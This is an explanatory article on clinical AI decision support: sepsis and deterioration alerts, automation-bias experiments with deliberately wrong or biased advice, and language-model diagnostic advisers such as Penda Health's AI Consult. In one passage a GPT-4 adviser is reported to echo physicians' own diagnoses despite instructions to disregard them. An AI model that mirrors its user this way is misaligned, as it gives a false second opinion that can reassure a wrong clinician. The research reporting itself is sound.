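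Building the system took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. The benefit to patients is harder to establish. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour treatment standard it reports to Medicare. Sendak and colleagues found 50.9% compliance before the launch, which could not double, so the institute must be using a stricter measure than theirs. Its claim compares treatment before and after the launch, and it comes from the group that built the system. Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a trial registration, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. Deaths were among the planned outcomes, but Duke appears not to have published the results.

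There is better evidence that the model itself works in other health systems. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that Valan and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. Another review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), calls the model's performance across health systems strong and says such results are uncommon. But this validation tested only how well the model identified sepsis, so it doesn't show whether a nurse's phone call changed anyone's care.

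### Alerting the team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sends alerts directly to its rapid response team, without a screening nurse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, one of the scores that Edelson and colleagues compared. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the team's mobile devices when the score reaches the highest-risk band, above 60. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the software sends no alert if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

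A 2026 study of this system by Nahass and colleagues in *NEJM AI* covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% afterwards, and the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for risk, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Without that adjustment, the odds fell by 24%, so the later patients seem to have been at somewhat lower risk already.

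Although the alert was automatic, the team formally responded in 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays, up from 25.3%. For every 100 stays, that is about 12 extra responses, while the adjusted result implies roughly three fewer deaths. The extra responses are unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because one in every three or four would have had to save a life. Patients who would have seen the team anyway may have seen it sooner. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* says the benefit probably came from a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and notifications to the team.

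Some of the fall in the death rate may not be a benefit. The score depends on vital signs and nursing assessments, so staff who check patients more often may catch brief abnormal readings that would once have gone unrecorded. That would add milder cases to the high-risk group and lower its death rate, as extra testing can do with kidney injury. Other changes in care could also have lowered the death rate. After a pilot at one hospital, RWJBarnabas quickly extended the system to the other ten, which left little time to compare hospitals with and without it.

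An older British study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), has similar limits. It compared two ward areas before and after an automatic system began sending abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). Here the team also gave more fluids and antibiotics, a change in care that could have helped.

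### Was it the team or the model?

None of these studies fully separates the team's effect from the model's. Kaiser's hospitals with alerts had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock who had no regular patients. Such nurses might prevent deaths even if they used a simple score calculated by hand. Escobar's team says the size of the benefit matches that in other studies of rapid response systems, some of which used manual scores.

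A randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar's team describes, comes closer to isolating the effect of the alert. The software sent alerts to a rapid response team for some patients and withheld them for others. Patients whose alerts were sent had shorter stays, but the alerts didn't change deaths or transfers to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives reason to doubt that adding a model to an existing team will produce a fall in deaths as large as the one in Kaiser's study.

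*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used regression discontinuity, the same method as the study of Welsh kidney alerts, to test a response based on the Epic Deterioration Index. Patients on either side of the cutoff were in the same hospital, so a general change in culture can't easily explain a difference between them. The study's summary reports a 10.4-point reduction in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac or respiratory arrests among 9,938 patients. However, rapid response calls depend on staff decisions as well as on patients' condition. If the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the doctor may not need to call the team. This study also counted fewer rapid responses as a success, although the New Jersey system was supposed to help partly by increasing them.

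The strongest evidence that a warning system can reduce deaths comes from a trial that randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. Its software searched nurses' documentation for signs of deterioration. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on units without it. But the trial compared having a warning system with having none, so it did not measure what a dedicated team adds. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign wards to have the same alerts sent either to a central nurse or to the bedside staff.

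## What happens when the advice is wrong or withdrawn

Alert logs are better at revealing under-trust than over-trust. When a doctor accepts wrong advice, the log records only that the doctor followed an alert, and it records nothing when the software misses a danger. In the San Francisco overdose, the nurse's misplaced trust in the barcode scan became known only because the boy became ill.

Researchers can sometimes find over-trust in ordinary practice by checking the software's output afterwards. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart traces that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. But a study like this can't show what the clinicians would have concluded without the software. To find that out, researchers can run an experiment in which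 they plant errors in the advice and compare the results with unaided decisions on similar cases.

Experimenters distinguish two kinds of over-trust. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as cancelling a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it.

### False alerts and missing alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested both errors with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated ordering system. Every case listed three or eight drugs, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient.

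In three cases the software was off, and in three it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In the other three it missed the dangerous drug and issued a false alert about a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference. They were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check.

| | Software off | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
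|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous order (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students caught about 51% of the dangerous orders without software but 22% with faulty software, so they missed more than half of the orders they would otherwise have caught.

Correct alerts prevented about 41 missed errors per 100 cases, while faulty software added 29. On these figures, the students would miss fewer dangerous orders with the software than without it if it flagged more than about 41% of them (29 ÷ (41 + 29)). But this assumes that people check equally carefully however accurate the software is. Lyell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people check less when it is very accurate, which would make them more likely to miss each remaining error.

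The experiment also can't separate the effects of the missing alert and the false one, because they always came together. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have assumed that the software had found the problem in that case. Students might have missed fewer dangerous orders if no alert had appeared.

Opening the drug reference didn't reliably protect students. In one version of the task, an interruption appeared while the student was looking at drug information. With faulty software, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, so nearly all had opened the reference at least once. Yet 59% of these students left out the safe drug and 79% missed the dangerous one. They may have looked up the wrong drug, or read the right page without taking it in.

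The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and no patient could come to harm. Hospital doctors may follow false alerts much less often. Physicians in Seoul followed only about 2% of them. The students believed their alerts were highly accurate, whereas most of the Seoul alerts were wrong. Frequent false alerts may therefore reduce commission errors, though with serious drawbacks. The Seoul data don't show how often the same physicians missed a dangerous order because no alert appeared.

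*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), an earlier review of 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, found a smaller effect. In the four medical studies it pooled, participants made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with erroneous computer support and 42% without it, a relative risk of 1.26 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.44). Three of these studies involved heart traces. The fourth compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, so it wasn't a clean test of wrong advice.

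In the Australian experiment, false alerts made students almost nine times as likely to leave out a safe drug. This increase is larger than in the pooled studies partly because few students would leave out a safe drug without an alert. Participants in the pooled studies were already wrong 42% of the time, so their risk could not have risen more than 2.4-fold.

Goddard also found four studies that recorded people's answers before and after they used a computer system. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, the share of right answers still rose from 29% to 50%, although participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of the cases they had right at the start. A system can therefore improve overall accuracy while misleading many people who were right without it.

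### Why explanations did not expose a biased model

One proposed safeguard is to show clinicians how the software reached its conclusion, so that they can spot bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

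A model rated the likelihood of each condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants also saw explanations of the ratings and 231 did not. Each explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not reverse the drop. The loss from the biased models was about four times the gain from the accurate model without heatmaps.

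A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. To reject the biased pneumonia rating, a clinician would have to notice that the colour lay over bone instead of lung, remember that bones thin with age, and work out that the model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who doesn't may take the coloured patch as reassurance that the model examined the X-ray carefully.

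A clinician who recognizes that the model's advice is wrong still has to make the diagnosis, and the participants misdiagnosed about a quarter of the cases without any software. Heatmaps can also look sensible when the advice is wrong. A model that misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia may highlight the same part of the lung that a doctor would examine.

More recent evidence on explanations is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained advice. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but two others found that explaining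 wrong advice lowered trust in it. So a hospital can't assume that an explanation is a safeguard without testing it on wrong advice.

In the review, the wrong advice itself had a more consistent effect, lowering clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. This agrees with the earlier experiments but isn't fully independent of them, because the study by Jabbour and colleagues is one of the nine. The count also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

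### Experienced readers and missed cancers

Experienced clinicians might recognize bad advice more easily. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

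| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct, so a department whose software was working properly could easily conclude that experience made little difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time.

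This experiment's internal validity is not as strong as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, claims. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these ratings with the radiologists' performance without AI. The two columns also describe different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The experienced radiologists may have been better at reading those 12 images but no better at resisting advice. However, the inexperienced radiologists were more likely than both other groups to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which suggests that the advice did affect their ratings.

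In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same images with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Like the students who received no warning about a dangerous drug, the readers missed more when the software did not flag the problem.

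The readers seemed to cope better with false marks. In the 14 cases where the software had marked healthy tissue, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They may have been following the software here too, rather than doubting it. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had marks scoring between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers had flagged a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did after seeing those scores.

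All the readers worked without AI first, and at the second reading they flagged fewer cases both with and without cancer. A general drift towards flagging fewer mammograms would also produce both results, even if nobody relied on the software. The 26 cancers that the software had found can help distinguish the two explanations, because a general drift should lower the readers' sensitivity for those cancers, while reliance on the software should raise it.

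The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that, on cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explain the drop in sensitivity, but a 6% change in this rate seems too small to account for a fall of 32 percentage points. Where readers look may matter more. In a Dutch eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. A cancer the software has missed will often lie in the part that gets less attention.

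Pesapane, a breast radiologist, advises colleagues to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. The dermatologists in the first section, who worked in this order, usually kept their right answers when the advice was wrong but seldom corrected their wrong answers when it was right. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians did better when they saw the advice first. Answering first probably offers some protection against bad advice, but it may also make people slower to accept good advice, so it is better suited to software that often errs than to software that is nearly always right.

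### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might still learn to distrust bad advice by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

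The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

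| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (right answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (right answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels affected what evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. Their average rating for this group, 69.5, is almost the same as the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. They may have been reporting how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. They left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and their rating for that group was almost exactly right.

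The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. On average, they treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and they still rated the useless drug at 47 even though they could see that treated and untreated patients recovered equally often.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a reading of the results that is more favourable to the physicians. Doctors learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians had no medical knowledge of the invented disease. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. It was therefore reasonable to follow its labels at first. But the instructions did say that the drug was unproven, so the physicians had good reason to judge its effectiveness from the recoveries they saw.

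Hospital staff who act on nearly every alert seldom see what happens to flagged patients who get no extra treatment, so they may credit the alert with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The Yale kidney trial avoided this problem by withholding alerts at random.

More direct feedback may not be enough either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians were each given 21 cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After every case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%).

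The participants could partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They accepted 84% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, and reported less trust in the wrong ones. The feedback had limited value because it could teach participants only that the AI was often wrong, not how to diagnose the next patient, who had a different illness. The researchers did not record participants' unaided answers, so some participants may have accepted wrong recommendations that matched their own mistaken opinions.

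### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The experiments so far measured how people respond to bad advice while they have it. Long use of good advice could also leave clinicians less able to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video.

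*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, some before and some after they began using it regularly. It reports that the share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might partly explain it.

The fall is large enough to matter, because finding more adenomas lowers the risk of later bowel cancer, but its size is uncertain. If about half of the procedures came from each period, the 95% interval for the fall would be roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. That interval is too narrow because it treats the procedures as independent, when only 19 doctors performed them. A marked decline in a few doctors' detection rates could have a large effect on the overall rate.

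A before-and-after comparison also can't show that AI caused the change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may have influenced the result. One candidate is the mix of patients, because the detection rate depends on more than skill:

detection rate = share of patients with adenomas × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

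Suppose 40% of patients have adenomas and doctors find at least one in 71% of those patients, for a detection rate of 28.4%. The rate would fall to 22.4% if doctors found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who had them, or if doctors were just as good at finding them but only 31.5% of later patients had any. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would help show whether detection was falling anyway.

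Later evidence doesn't settle the question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a prospective study by a Norwegian team, measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on lost skill as inconsistent and reports that one prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small, so a study that counts only larger polyps could miss a decline in doctors' ability to find small ones.

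If AI use does explain the Polish result, doctors may have lost some ability to recognize adenomas, or they may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively. A reminder to search carefully might fix the second problem, but the first would probably take practice without the software. Either problem would also make doctors less likely to catch what the software misses while it is on, because they have to find those adenomas unaided.

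Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 adenomas, and the doctor finds 80% of the ten it misses. Together they miss two. If the doctor's unaided detection rate drops to 60%, they miss four, twice as many, even though the software works as well as before. A hospital that tracked only assisted colonoscopies would see detection fall from 98% to 96%, a change small enough to be mistaken for chance variation.

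## Language models as advisers and as alerts

Each system discussed so far addressed a narrow question, such as whether a dose was too high or a mole looked malignant. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text, can generate comments on a patient's whole record and fluent arguments for its conclusions.

This breadth makes it harder to know how far to trust the advice. A hospital can measure how often its sepsis alert is right, and the figure will roughly hold for the next alert on the same ward. A language model may be excellent on chest pain and poor on rashes, so a single accuracy figure is little help in judging its next answer. A model can also suggest different diagnoses to different doctors for the same written case, as Everett, Bunning and colleagues found in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

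Plain-language explanations could help doctors check a diagnosis, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out, but they could also make a wrong diagnosis sound right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

A study that Xuhai "Orson" Xu and colleagues published in August 2026 comes close. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in words. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. At those rates, laypeople's overall accuracy would improve only if the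 AI was right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)).

Physicians' accuracy stayed about the same even when the advice was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they already know, but for other people the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

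### Planted errors and trained physicians

Physicians in Pakistan seemed much easier to mislead in a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

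Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes the three vignettes where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. The average also includes participants who never saw the errors, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

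But the trial can't show that wrong advice was worse than no advice, because both groups in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) had access to ChatGPT's recommendations. The gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

That help may have been large. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. In the trial with planted errors, the unadjusted averages imply a score of about 62% on the three affected vignettes, again assuming that the groups did equally well on the others. The comparison is rough, because the vignettes may have been easier and the physicians more skilled, but physicians may have done better with the flawed recommendations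 than they would have done alone. Such a benefit might also explain why Xu's physicians seemed more resistant, if that study compared their accuracy with their own unaided performance.

Another possible objection is that the trial only shows the effect of false information in general. A physician who read the same mistaken reasoning in a specialist's letter might have done just as badly. To find out, researchers would need a control group that received the same text, errors included, as the opinion of a human colleague. They would also need a group that received the error-free text under the same label. Then:

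effect of the machine as a source = (drop in score from errors labelled as AI) − (drop in score from the same errors labelled as human)

A result near zero would support the objection. The patient would be no better off, but the remedy would be different, because reminding doctors that the advice came from a machine would do little good if they were equally ready to believe a colleague.

### Colours that signal confidence

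Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the same team's plan for a follow-up trial of a nudge, a small change to the screen meant to make doctors more critical. Physicians again diagnose six vignettes, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which are deliberately flawed. Half of the physicians also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a colour beside each recommendation.

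Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) set the colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The colour is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, green if the average is 100%, and orange in between.

The effects on wrong and right advice should be considered separately because, with half of the recommendations flawed, general suspicion of the advice could raise the overall score.

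A clinic could produce such signals today by sending each recommendation to several models, though this would cost some money and cause some delay. It is less certain that the colours would be informative. Other models may easily detect planted errors, because someone has altered the recommendation so that it no longer fits the case. When a model makes its own mistake, the case may be misleading, and the other models may make the same mistake with equal confidence. The stated accuracy could also mislead, since accuracy on standard datasets may not carry over to a particular clinic's patients.

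The share of wrong advice also matters, just as prevalence does for alerts. Suppose a red signal appears beside 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 86% of the red signals will mark wrong advice, but in a clinic where 10% are wrong, only 40% will. A doctor in that clinic who had learned to reject anything marked red would mostly be rejecting good advice, though a red signal would still be a good reason to check the recommendation.

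### Whose answer comes first

Pesapane suggests that radiologists answer before seeing the advice, and this could also apply to advice from language models. In Xu's study, people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians did this, particularly when the recommendation came with a written explanation.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives a reason for the opposite order. Seventy US physicians spent an hour on up to six vignettes, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

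Physicians averaged 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI-second group had averaged 75% before seeing the analysis. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again, which the study could not rule out because no group revised its answers without AI.

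These results are compatible with Xu's. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, above the physicians' unaided 75%, and nobody had planted errors in its advice. If doctors follow advice more when they see it first, that would usually have raised their scores here. Even in this trial, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after physicians saw the AI's second opinion, but rose in 52.

Who answered first also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did, even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first may reassure a physician who is wrong. Developers could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has produced its own.

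Vignettes also present all the findings at once, whereas in a real consultation the doctor has to decide what to ask and examine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken consultations in which the AI made suggestions while the physician was still gathering information, and it found a sign of overreliance. Advice given this early could influence which facts the doctor collects, as well as how the doctor interprets them.

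### A language model that checks every visit

AI Consult uses a language model more like an alert. It checks patient records at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The clinics treat outpatients, most of whom have infections or other everyday complaints, so the results may not apply to hospital wards. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

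The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, less reassuring review, in which physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's sample would have been about three in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool had changed. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, so some of it must have followed the guidelines and still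 been harmful for the patient concerned.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. Clinicians may have trusted some of these too much, while others may have repeated what the clinician already planned to do. Clinicians also fully removed a risk from their own initial notes in 118 cases. They changed nothing in 62% of all cases.

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for feedback. Whenever a clinician completes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

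- Green appears as a tick and means the model has found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert interrupts the clinician but is not a hard stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and leave the record unchanged. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

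### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The team could then compare how many visits in each group were "left in red", meaning the last check of at least one section was red.

At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were doing little about them. The team had already fixed several problems during testing. An early design checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another.

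Watching clinicians at work revealed more problems. The software had slowed down as more people used it, so engineers rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians wrote their notes after patients had gone to collect their medicine, so the team coached them to write during the visit. Penda also changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't have.

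In March, the team began a campaign to increase use of the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used it, and leaders discussed cases where a red alert had improved care. Clinicians also saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues' rates. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Much of that difference arose because clinicians with the tool got fewer red alerts in the first place. By the end, 35% of visits with the tool started with a red result, compared with 45–50% without it. In the silent group, roughly five in six visits that started red also ended red. At that rate, about 29% of visits with the tool would have ended red, which accounts for about half of the fall from 40% to 20%. Clinicians' responses to the alerts would explain the rest.

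Korom and colleagues plausibly interpret the fall in initial red results as learning, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid red results. Their notes grew longer, to a median of 600 characters compared with 490 in the other group. A hospital that ranks its staff by how many alerts they clear gives them a reason to clear alerts whether or not the patient benefits.

### Fewer errors in the record

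To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. During the first month, before the campaign, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that chance could explain.

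OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A more basic limitation is that the physicians rated care from the records alone, so a clinician who gave the same care but described it more fully could have received a better rating. This would most affect the history ratings, which improved the most.

The ratings also show how informative the colours were. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, by that section's final colour, whether or not the clinician saw the colour.

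| Section of the record | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, an error was at least twice as likely with a red result as with a green one. For tests, the colour gave no useful information. Even when the result for treatment was green, there was a one-in-three chance of an error by the reviewers' standards. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly about which treatments contained errors (kappa 0.22), so the exact figures are uncertain.

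A green result deserves particular caution. Most alert systems show nothing when they find no problem, whereas AI Consult displays a tick. Its designers added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. But a tick looks even more like approval than silence does, so it may encourage clinicians to trust the system too much.

The median visit also lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The extra time was concentrated in visits where the software ran many checks.

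### What happened to patients

Two patients died during the rollout after the software had produced red alerts about their care. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have access to the tool. The software was running silently, so the clinician could not see its several alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The alerts recommended oxygen, but they did not display reliably at that early stage, and Korom and colleagues don't know whether the clinician saw them.

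Across all visits, however, patients did about equally well. Staff phoned them eight days later, and only about 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

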